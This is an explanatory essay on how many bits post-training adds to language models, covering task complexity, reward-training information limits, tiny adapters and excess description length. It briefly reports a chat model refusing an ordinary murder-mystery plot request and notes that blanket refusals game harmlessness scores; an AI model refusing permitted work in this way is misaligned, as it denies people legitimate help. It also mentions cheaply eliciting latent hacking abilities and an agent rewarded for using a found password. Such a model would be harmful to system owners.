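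Storing one bit for each of seven billion weights still takes seven billion bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that the training data are usually far smaller. The largest dataset they used takes about 3 × 10⁷ bits, while the smallest model they trained on it has 3 × 10⁹ weights. Sending the data and repeating the training would therefore take about a hundredth as many bits as sending one bit per weight.

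Training fewer parameters in the first place shortens the description more effectively. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small random subset of parameters and kept the rest fixed. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A random seed can specify which parameters to train, so only their values need many bits. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000. A reinforcement learning method from 2026 trains only 13 parameters. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can be enough to unlock much of its best performance.

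A prompt, a set of examples and a list of weights are hard to compare directly because they are measured in different units (tokens, examples and parameters). Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three to bits by treating each as part of a computer program.

### Task complexity

In their definition, a task T consists of a set of inputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. On GSM8K, this is the fraction of word problems it solves. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

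C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional version also gives the program a model's weights θ, which do not count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

Kolmogorov complexity would not be suitable here, because it is the length of the shortest program that reproduces a single string exactly. A task can have infinitely many inputs, and a program that solves 90% of them may be much shorter than one that solves them all.

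A model θ is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. For example, a model is (5,000 bits, 70%)-adaptable to GSM8K if some program of at most 5,000 bits gets it to solve 70% of the problems. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but a pre-trained model is (b, δ)-adaptable with a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small or high, so they plot how the score rises with program length.

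They use Python programs and do not count the code of standard libraries. They build three kinds:

- A data program contains a sample of the training examples, compressed with a prequential code. It trains the model on them as it decodes them, and then answers the test questions.
- An adapter program contains the weights of a LoRA adapter, either at 16 bits each or at a precision that the training procedure selects.
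- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt with a few examples, in some cases with an explanation of the task, as in URIAL.

Only the finished program counts toward the length, so an adapter adds only its weights, even if finding it took hundreds of thousands of examples. Among the shortest programs, those with prompts scored best. Programs with data scored best at medium lengths, and the longest programs on the curve all contained adapters or full sets of weights.

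The table gives some results for pre-trained models. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. IFEval contains requests with rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lower case.

| Model | Task | Score | Program length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 × 10⁶ |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 34.43 BLEU | 3,992 |
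| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% (its maximum) | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 68.5% (its maximum) | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | 58.4% (its maximum) | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

Without adaptation, no model solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU in translation.

Most of the 4,358 bits are ordinary Python code. The script for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program uses a prompt, as the best short programs generally did, the compressed prompt takes only 654 bits, or 82 bytes. By the same calculation, the translation prompt takes 288 bits. Nobody could fit arithmetic or a French dictionary into so little space, so the model must already have had these abilities. For these two tasks, this is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

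Raising Olmo3-32B's score the last few points, from 72.2% to 78.4%, required a program about 275 times as long, roughly the size of one photograph. The abilities needed for the remaining problems may be harder to reach, or the model may lack them.

The figure for SmolLM3 is about the size of the whole model, since three billion weights at 16 bits each take 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. Its best score seems to have come from a program that listed every fine-tuned weight. If the training run is reproducible, a much shorter program could rebuild the same weights from the training script and the full GSM8K training data, which compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits. The complexity at that score is therefore at most about a thousandth of the figure in the table, which, like all these lengths, is only an upper bound.

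The formal hypothesis also requires the tasks to be complex without a model, which remains untested. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate C(T_δ), because doing so would require finding the shortest program that, without a language model, solves word problems or translates French. They chose tasks for which a high value is plausible.

### Removing bits or moving them

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. These models scored higher than the base versions, with SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rising from 58.4% to 82.8%. Programs longer than about 10⁴ bits hardly improved their scores, whereas the base version of Olmo3-7B had needed 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its maximum on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training "collapses" the complexity of reaching strong performance, and interpret this as making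 accessible what the model learned in pre-training.

The same collapse in complexity would appear if post-training had put new information into the weights. Suppose the task is to output a random file of a million bits. With a base model that was not trained on the file, the program must contain about a million bits. If a developer then trains the model until it has memorized the file, a short prompt is enough. The complexity falls because this later training, not pre-training, stored the file's content in the weights, so the program no longer has to contain it.

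The general relation is

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ′) + K(θ′ | θ) + a constant

One way to reach the score from the base weights θ is to build the post-trained weights θ′ and then run the short program that reaches the score from θ′. The experiments show that C(T_δ | θ′) is small, but they do not measure K(θ′ | θ), the length of the edit that post-training made.

For complete post-training, the size of the compressed data gives no useful limit on the length of the edit. Olmo3's post-training used 45 billion tokens. Even at 1 bit per token, the data would take 4.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, more than the 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits that a model with seven billion weights can hold at an estimated 3.6 bits per weight. The true edit may be much shorter, but the argument that worked for LIMA's 1,000 examples cannot show that it is. Small fine-tuning runs are short edits, but nobody has shown the same for post-training at the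 scale developers now use.

The choice of tests makes the problem worse. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the collapse. To separate this effect, they also ran the comparison on translation and on a dataset of explained inferences. Using a different test removes the most direct form of memorisation, but the post-training data could still have taught the models something useful for the new test.

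### The critics

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested whether a few examples are enough for post-training. Base models were fine-tuned on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples and had not levelled off at the largest amount of data tested. Formatting mistakes nearly stopped declining after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling.

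Another comparison used two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples and one on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K version's in 0.24%. LIMA's good results with human judges may therefore have depended heavily on style.

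Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score is part of their definition. A model can reach 72% with a few thousand bits and still need far more for 90%, so slow improvement at high scores doesn't rule out a short edit that reaches lower ones. This answers the objection to the formal hypothesis but gives up part of the original hypothesis, that post-training mainly supplied a format. The comparison of the two Llama models also shows that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Both used 1,000 examples, but one solved three times as many problems as the other.

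In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 news events from after its training data ended. They then asked questions that required combining an event with another fact, such as who the father of the year's most streamed singer is. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% for a model they had first trained in multi-step reasoning.

The base model cannot have learned about those events in pre-training. Describing them takes only 9,000 bits, assuming 100 sentences of 30 tokens at 3 bits per token. Under the formal definition, the base model is therefore adaptable to questions about this news with a short program. This makes the formal hypothesis weaker than the original, because it requires only that the addition be small, whether or not it contains new knowledge.

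Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, objects to the word "superficial". In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published on Interconnects, he grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks. But those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, and he thinks this is why Meta would not train its chat models on LIMA's data alone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests.

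He nevertheless agrees that post-training mostly draws out and amplifies behaviour that the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine and gains more from adjusting the car during the year than from the next chassis. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve mathematics scores more than training on millions of worked solutions, which he takes as strong support for this view. He disagrees with Zhou and colleagues mainly about how much post-training matters, since even a short edit can have a large effect.

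Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where in the network a change takes place. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final matrix converts the result into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this matrix in base Llama 2 models to imitate the chat versions, and counted any resulting improvement as superficial. On average, this training recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. They conclude that alignment is mostly but not entirely superficial, and that the remainder involves reasoning and the use of context. In one example, the partly adapted model set out a problem in the chat model's orderly style but got the sum wrong.

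This superficial change takes many bits to describe. The final matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million entries, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same approach on Olmo3-7B, the programs were longer and less accurate than the best ones they had found. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single matrix can extract it. Their reply is fair, but it partly replaces one meaning of "superficial" (shallow) with another (short). A 654-bit prompt is short, yet it acts through every layer of the network.

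### Bits and safety

Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that they "adapt" models to a task, and avoid the word "align" to prevent confusion with AI safety research. Their main tasks are mathematics, translation and instruction following. These tasks do not test whether a model is honest, refuses to help with a crime or behaves well when nobody is watching, so the bit counts do not measure alignment training in the AI safety sense.

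There is less direct evidence on safety. In only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples did the assistant decline all or part of a request. The model replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit. URIAL's prompt, which contains three examples, raised the safety score of Llama 2 7B from 1.57 to 4.29 out of 5. A version with eight examples, about 2,000 tokens in total, raised it to 4.97, compared with 5.00 for the chat version of the model.

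Chen and colleagues found that safety was the easiest part to reproduce. Changing only the final matrix lowered the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's replies to dangerous questions from 3.84 to 1.00, the same score as the chat model. Most of the divergence between the base and chat models was in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, where the new matrix reduced it to nearly zero. Fine-tuning on the LIMA examples raised the harmfulness score to 4.63, perhaps because the model got better at doing what users asked. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related "superficial safety alignment hypothesis", which attributes gains in safety to small changes in the direction of a model's decisions.

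However, these tests are easy to satisfy. A program that answers every dangerous question with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect harmlessness score. It needs no language model and takes a few hundred bits, so C(T_δ) is already tiny. The formal hypothesis doesn't cover this task, because it concerns only tasks that are complex until a program can use a model.

A more demanding score would also count unnecessary refusals as failures. Lin and colleagues report, for example, that the chat version of Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. Telling that request apart from a real request for help with a murder requires understanding language and people's intentions. A program written from scratch to do this would be very long. Pre-training may supply most of that understanding, in which case a short edit could be enough to use it. Task complexity could measure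 how short that edit can be, but the published bit counts do not include a test for unnecessary refusals.

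## How much information does reward training put into a model?

The length of the compressed training data is an upper limit on the length of an edit, and in supervised fine-tuning that limit grows with every token of the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs a different count because the model writes the replies itself and only the scores come from outside. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) uses this difference to estimate how much a model can learn from each kind of training. A demonstration provides roughly one bit per token. An episode, which is one attempt at a task followed by a score, provides about one bit in total if the score only marks the attempt as right or wrong.

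### One bit per episode

The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on rewards. The model samples a reply y, a grader scores it, and training adjusts the weights by

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y)

Here ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes the reply more probable, and the advantage A is the reply's reward minus the average reward for replies to the same prompt. Anyone who has the current model can compute the direction without knowing the grader's standard. Only A depends on the grader, so the episode cannot provide more information about that standard than A contains. If A can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, however long the reply is.

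Alice and Bob, the sender and receiver of the prequential code, can use the same fact. Suppose both have the base model θ, the problems, the training program and its random seed. Bob can sample exactly the replies that Alice's model wrote, so she only has to send him the scores:

K(θ′ | θ, problems) ≤ bits of scores + bits of script and seed + a constant

In one of the lab's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, this gives

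10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

The 1,000 LIMA demonstrations compress to nearly five times as much. The smallest LoRA adapter for the model, with rank 1, has 3 million parameters, which gives it more than enough capacity even at one bit per parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rewards, without any demonstrations, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million episodes, which supply at most 5.3 million bits, about 1/4,700 of the 25 billion bits that a much smaller model, with seven billion weights, can hold.

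The true figures are lower, because a pass-or-fail score carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail score provides an average of 0.47 bits when a model succeeds 90% of the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, and none when it never succeeds. An article from the Dwarkesh Podcast compares this with supervised learning. If a model gives the correct one-word answer a probability of 1/1,000, showing it the answer provides 10 bits, while telling it whether its own guess is right provides 0.011 bits on average.

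When the problems have known answers, Alice can shorten the message further by sending the answer key and letting Bob mark every attempt himself. At 10 bits per answer, the key to 10,000 problems takes 100,000 bits, whether the model attempts each problem 32 times or 3,000 times.

A model can learn a lot even when the bit count is low. The rules of Go fit in a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, and a network that starts from random weights can use that program to become a superhuman player by playing against itself. The bit count limits how much information comes in from outside, but a network can use computation to develop a lot of skill from a little information.

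### Do small adapters confirm the count?

If reward training adds so little, a tiny adapter should be enough. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of the experiments. In a larger run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, models trained with adapters of different sizes improved almost identically to fully fine-tuned ones, and both kinds began to backtrack and check their own work. But in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, as they would if they had run out of capacity.

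These results fit the counting argument, but small adapters could also succeed for other reasons. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis, varied the amount of information in the reward. One version scored only the final answer, another scored each step of the reasoning, and a third used a stronger model to score every token. If information determined the necessary adapter size, the denser rewards should have needed larger adapters, but rank 1 was enough for all three. With scores for every token, for example, a rank-1 adapter reached 42.7% on MATH, against 42.0% for full fine-tuning.

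Gernitis concludes that the stability of training matters more than information. His runs were too small to settle this. They produced 1,600 replies of at most 1,536 tokens each, or under 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for his model has about a million parameters and could hold perhaps two million bits, so even the densest reward may not have filled it. His step-by-step reward did show that extra bits can train the wrong behavior. The model learned to write more and more steps until it hit the length limit without giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

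A larger adapter can even lower a model's score. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on very hard mathematics problems with adapters of eight sizes. Ranks 1 and 4 tied for the best score, 79.3%, while rank 64 scored 73.1% and rank 128 only 4.7%. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to batch size, the learning-rate schedule and other training details. Two other base models of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, reached only 2.7% and 2.3% with the best ordinary LoRA adapters. The same number of episodes can therefore teach different models very different amounts, partly because a model that almost always fails gets almost no information from its scores.

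### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. Instead of learning two thin matrices for each weight matrix, as LoRA does, their method, TinyLoRA, takes its directions from the existing weights. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and represent the few directions in which W acts most strongly (two in the main experiments). Each P is a small, fixed random matrix that determines one way of mixing those directions. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. All the matrices in the model can share the same numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

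The adapter has 13 numbers of 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues report that reward training with this adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and that training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model uses capacity to copy the wording as well as the method. With rewards, features that help solve the problem correlate with higher scores, and the effects of the others average out.

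The experiment also shows how loose the one-bit-per-episode limit can be. Training made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 episodes. The adapter can hold at most 208 bits, so it stored less than 0.3% of the 90,000 bits the limit allows.

The 208-bit figure calls for caution because it leaves out several sources of information. It measures an edit to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so most of what separates a base model from an assistant was already in place. The figure also excludes the code that builds the adapter, which would probably make up most of a complete program, as code did in the shortest task-complexity programs. The choice of learning rate adds at most log₂ 7, or 2.8, bits, because the researchers tried seven rates and kept the best for each adapter size.

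The starting score is a more serious problem. The untrained model scores 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in one of its tables, which lists 76.0% for a smaller model with three billion weights. The table's figures for untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so a different prompt may explain the gap. If 88.2% is right, reward training of 13 numbers added about 3 points on GSM8K instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers made the model worse.

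The table also covers harder tests, after training on harder problems:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

The 13 numbers still provide about two thirds of the average gain from full training, so the main result does not depend on the disputed score.

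This result may depend on using Qwen models. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have been pre-trained on similar problems, and that they typically need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for equal performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. The researchers suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs, and that training may only have to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

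All their tests were in mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the method to programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on rewards, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the result and rounded its values. The compressed adapters kept 84% to 97% of the original's performance and were on average about 15,000 times smaller.

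Their purpose was to prove that the training would carry over to new problems. If an update takes C bits in a code chosen beforehand, and the developer measures its accuracy on m training problems with many attempts at each, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy on new problems from the same source is lower by at most

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.103, or about 10 percentage points. For 320,000 bits it is 385 points, which guarantees nothing. The bound is tighter for short updates because there are too few of them for one to fit thousands of problems by luck. The guarantee applies only to problems like those in training, and only to what the grader scores.

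### How far do the outputs move?

Reward training also changes the probabilities of the model's replies. With the usual KL penalty, it tries to maximise

J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

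π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward for reply x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into J, with the divergence in nats, makes π₀ cancel out:

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

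The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence for each reply. Suppose the starting model gives a helpful reply with probability 1/8 and an unhelpful one with probability 7/8, and exp(r/β) is 7 times as large for the helpful reply. The two then have equal weight, so the probability of a helpful reply rises to 1/2 and its code length falls from 3 bits to 1. A reply that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

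Given π₀, anyone who knows the reward function and β can work out π*. So a reward with a short description defines, in principle, a short edit to π₀. In practice, a network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and training may not find it.

The reward counts as almost conclusive evidence when the penalty weight β is small, and justifies only a modest update when β is large. With no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same divergence. Some developers leave the penalty out, as Morris and colleagues did on GSM8K.

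A simpler method changes the outputs without any training. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. To find the divergence, let u be the fraction of the model's replies that score lower than a given one. For a single random reply, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

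KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits per reply. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every possible reply is improbable, so that the samples are almost always different. If the model has only two possible replies, equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit. The best of 16 can beat a single reply from the same model up to 94% of the time, so a few bits of divergence can bring a large improvement in reward. They can also do damage if the reward favours the wrong replies.

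### Why reward training stays close to the starting model

Even without a KL penalty, reward training tends to change a model's outputs less than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They used both methods on the same prompts, with dozens of settings for each and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained models did nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised ones got noticeably worse.

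Their explanation is that reward training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from replies it has just sampled itself, so it can only reinforce what it already does sometimes. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight. Discarding the failed attempts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the closest distribution that always succeeds, at a divergence of log₂ 8 = 3 bits from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful distribution that the model can represent. Demonstrations may contain correct solutions in a style the model would almost never use, and imitating them moves the model much further from its original distribution.

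To check this, they built a small image task in which a network saw a digit and could answer with any digit of the same parity. The KL divergence from the original network to the trained one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised training on the labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused even less forgetting than reward training. Reward training's advantage therefore comes from the choice of target, and training on demonstrations can have the same advantage.

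The relationship is weaker in language models. The same divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, which did not include models as large as those of the leading companies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several models and datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that both kinds of training made full-rank changes to the weights, so a small change in outputs need not come from an update with a simple structure.

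### Longer training and richer feedback

By 2026, developers were training models on much longer tasks than the mathematics problems in these experiments. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits per token, while reward training on long reasoning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a million tokens, reward training provides less than 1 bit per million tokens. Longer tasks therefore do not raise the limit per episode, though more episodes raise the total. At one bit per episode, matching the estimated capacity of a model with seven billion weights would take 25 billion episodes, or 250 trillion tokens if each episode is 10,000 tokens long. Leading developers rarely publish their episode counts, so the total information from reward training in current models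 is unknown.

Alignment training often has no correct answers to learn from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, each human choice between two replies provides at most one bit. The reward model trained on these choices may then score millions of replies, but its scores add no information about what people want. If Bob has the prompts, the training programs and the models that wrote the replies, he can rebuild both the reward model and the final model from 100,000 comparisons, which contain at most 100,000 bits of human judgement.

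Richer feedback raises the limit on how much information training can put into a model. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares a score from 1 to 10, which carries at most 3.3 bits, with written comments of 1,024 tokens, which could carry up to 17,600. The comments would reach that maximum only if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. At 2 bits per token, they would compress to about 2,000 bits, still hundreds of times more than the score.

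A teacher model can also grade every token of a student's reply, as in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*. The article cites results from Qwen's developers, who reached 74.4% on a competition mathematics test with this method and 67.6% with ordinary reward training, which used ten times as much compute. How many bits this adds depends on whether Bob already has the teacher. If he does, he can compute all the grades himself. If he doesn't, the training may transfer a lot of information the teacher learned elsewhere, and the one-bit argument no longer applies.

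The argument also must change for agents, which read files, web pages and program output while they work. The score may still be a single bit, but the model's actions now depend on text it did not write. If an agent finds a password in a file, uses it and gets a reward, training makes the model more likely to produce that password, so the weights can absorb far more than one bit from a single success. Bob can still reproduce the run from the scores if the files and programs are fixed and he has copies. If the agent used the live internet, Alice would also have to send him whatever it read there.

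## Can description length tell drawing out an ability from teaching a new one?

The number of bits in the labels or rewards sets an upper limit on how much a training run can add from outside, but it does not show whether the model already had the ability it displays afterwards. Elicitation means drawing out an ability the model already has, and teaching means giving it one it lacks. The difference matters when judging what a model could be made to do. If a model knows how to break into a computer network but does not show it when asked, someone with a few examples and a small budget may be able to bring the ability out. Otherwise, that person needs enough data and computation to teach it.

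Test scores cannot show whether fine-tuning drew out an ability or taught a new one. A model that fails every question may lack the ability or just not use it, and after fine-tuning both kinds of model may reach the same accuracy and loss. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have often drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Testing a model only by asking it the questions can therefore underestimate its abilities.

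The course of a model's learning contains more information than its final accuracy. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to match medical terms with their codes in a standard catalogue. Latent knowledge best predicted how fast a model learned a pair. This is information that the pre-trained model contained but did not reliably produce as its most probable answer. Two models could end with similar accuracy after memorising different facts early, learning others late and forgetting some they had previously got right.

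### Surplus and excess description length

The prequential code reflects the course of learning because it encodes each label with a model trained on the labels before it. Its total length also depends on the number of labels, which can make comparisons misleading. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared pre-trained features by how easy they make a task to learn. On 60 handwritten digits, features from a network trained on digits gave a code of 94 nats, and those from a network trained on photographs gave 123. On 31,936 digits the order reversed, with 4,898 nats for the digit features and 2,165 for the photograph features.

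Their remedy is to choose a target loss ε and count only the code length above it. They call the result the surplus description length (SDL):

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new examples after training on i examples. Once the learner's loss stays below the target, further examples add nothing to the SDL. At a target of 0.1 nats, the photograph features had an SDL of 261 nats. With the digit features, the total had reached 1,705 nats and the loss was still above the target, so their SDL was more than 1,705 nats.

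SDL requires a target and enough data to reach it, and fine-tuning datasets are often too small. Donoway and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the model it actually became. Excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) − n · L_test(θ*)

where n is the number of training examples, θ* is the final set of weights, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average code length for labels it has not seen, from the same source.

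Alice and Bob again start with the same model, and Bob has the inputs but not the labels. The sum is the length of Alice's message. After decoding it and finishing the training, Bob has the final model, but he would still need n · L_test(θ*) bits to get the labels of n new examples. EDL is the length of the message minus this number of bits. It measures how much of the message became knowledge in the model that also helps with new examples. Further passes over the same data do not lengthen the message, but they raise EDL if they lower the test loss.

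Donoway and colleagues also relate EDL to a version of SDL that covers the same n examples and uses as its target L*, the lowest loss that any model of the same kind can reach:

EDL = SDL − n · (L_test(θ*) − L*)

The final model's loss cannot be lower than L*, so EDL is never larger than SDL, and they are equal if training finds the best model. This version drops Whitney and colleagues' rule that no term may be negative.

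Consider two training runs with 100 examples each. Both start with a loss of 3 bits per label and end with a test loss of 0.5 bits. In the fast run, the first five labels cost 3 bits each and the remaining 95 cost 0.5 bits each:

EDL = (5 × 3 + 95 × 0.5) − 100 × 0.5 = 62.5 − 50 = 12.5 bits

In the slow run, the loss falls evenly from 3 bits to 0.5 over all 100 examples, so a label costs about 1.75 bits on average:

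EDL ≈ 100 × 1.75 − 100 × 0.5 = 125 bits

The two models look identical to each other both before and after training, but the slow one took in ten times as much information during training. Donoway and colleagues associate a small EDL, relative to the improvement, with elicitation, and a large one with teaching.

### What raises and lowers the figure

Donoway and colleagues use five simplified models of learning to show how EDL behaves. The simplest has random labels. If there are four equally likely labels and the model keeps guessing evenly, encoding 100 labels takes 200 bits. Encoding 100 new ones takes another 200, because training on random labels can't help the model predict new ones, so EDL is zero. A model that memorises the training labels and becomes confident about new ones has a test loss above 2 bits per label, which makes its EDL negative.

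EDL therefore doesn't count memorized information that doesn't help on new examples, even though that information takes up room in the weights. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained an adapter with 197,000 parameters on random token sequences, and it stored about 650,000 bits about them. On random sequences outside the training set, its gain was less than a quarter of a bit per sequence.

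A tiny amount of training can cause a large improvement when the model already has the ability. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to three ways of responding to "What is 2 + 2?": give the sum, describe the question, or give another expression with the same value. A single example with the answer "4" takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to encode and settles which response is wanted, so EDL is 1.6 bits. Without the example, every later question of this kind would take 1.6 bits, or nearly 1,600 bits for a thousand of them.

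Donoway and colleagues go further and argue that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits about the rule behind the data. Their proposition assumes m equally likely rules and k possible labels. It also assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the same number of rules, m/k, predict each label. They conclude that the example adds log₂ k bits to EDL while improving generalisation by log₂ m bits. But if only one rule predicts the observed label, then m/k = 1, so m = k and the two quantities are equal. With a yes-or-no label, these assumptions mean there can be only two rules, and one bit is enough to choose between them. Donoway and colleagues note in the proof that the quantities are equal when k = m, but treat this as a special case.

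An uneven split between the labels gives a clearer example. Let there be 1,024 equally likely rules, of which one predicts "yes" for a certain input and 1,023 predict "no". The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so seeing it costs 10 bits. It also identifies the rule, so later labels cost nothing and EDL is 10 bits. But "yes" is the right label only once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the learner sees "no", which costs 0.0014 bits and rules out almost nothing. The expected information is

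(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.01 bits

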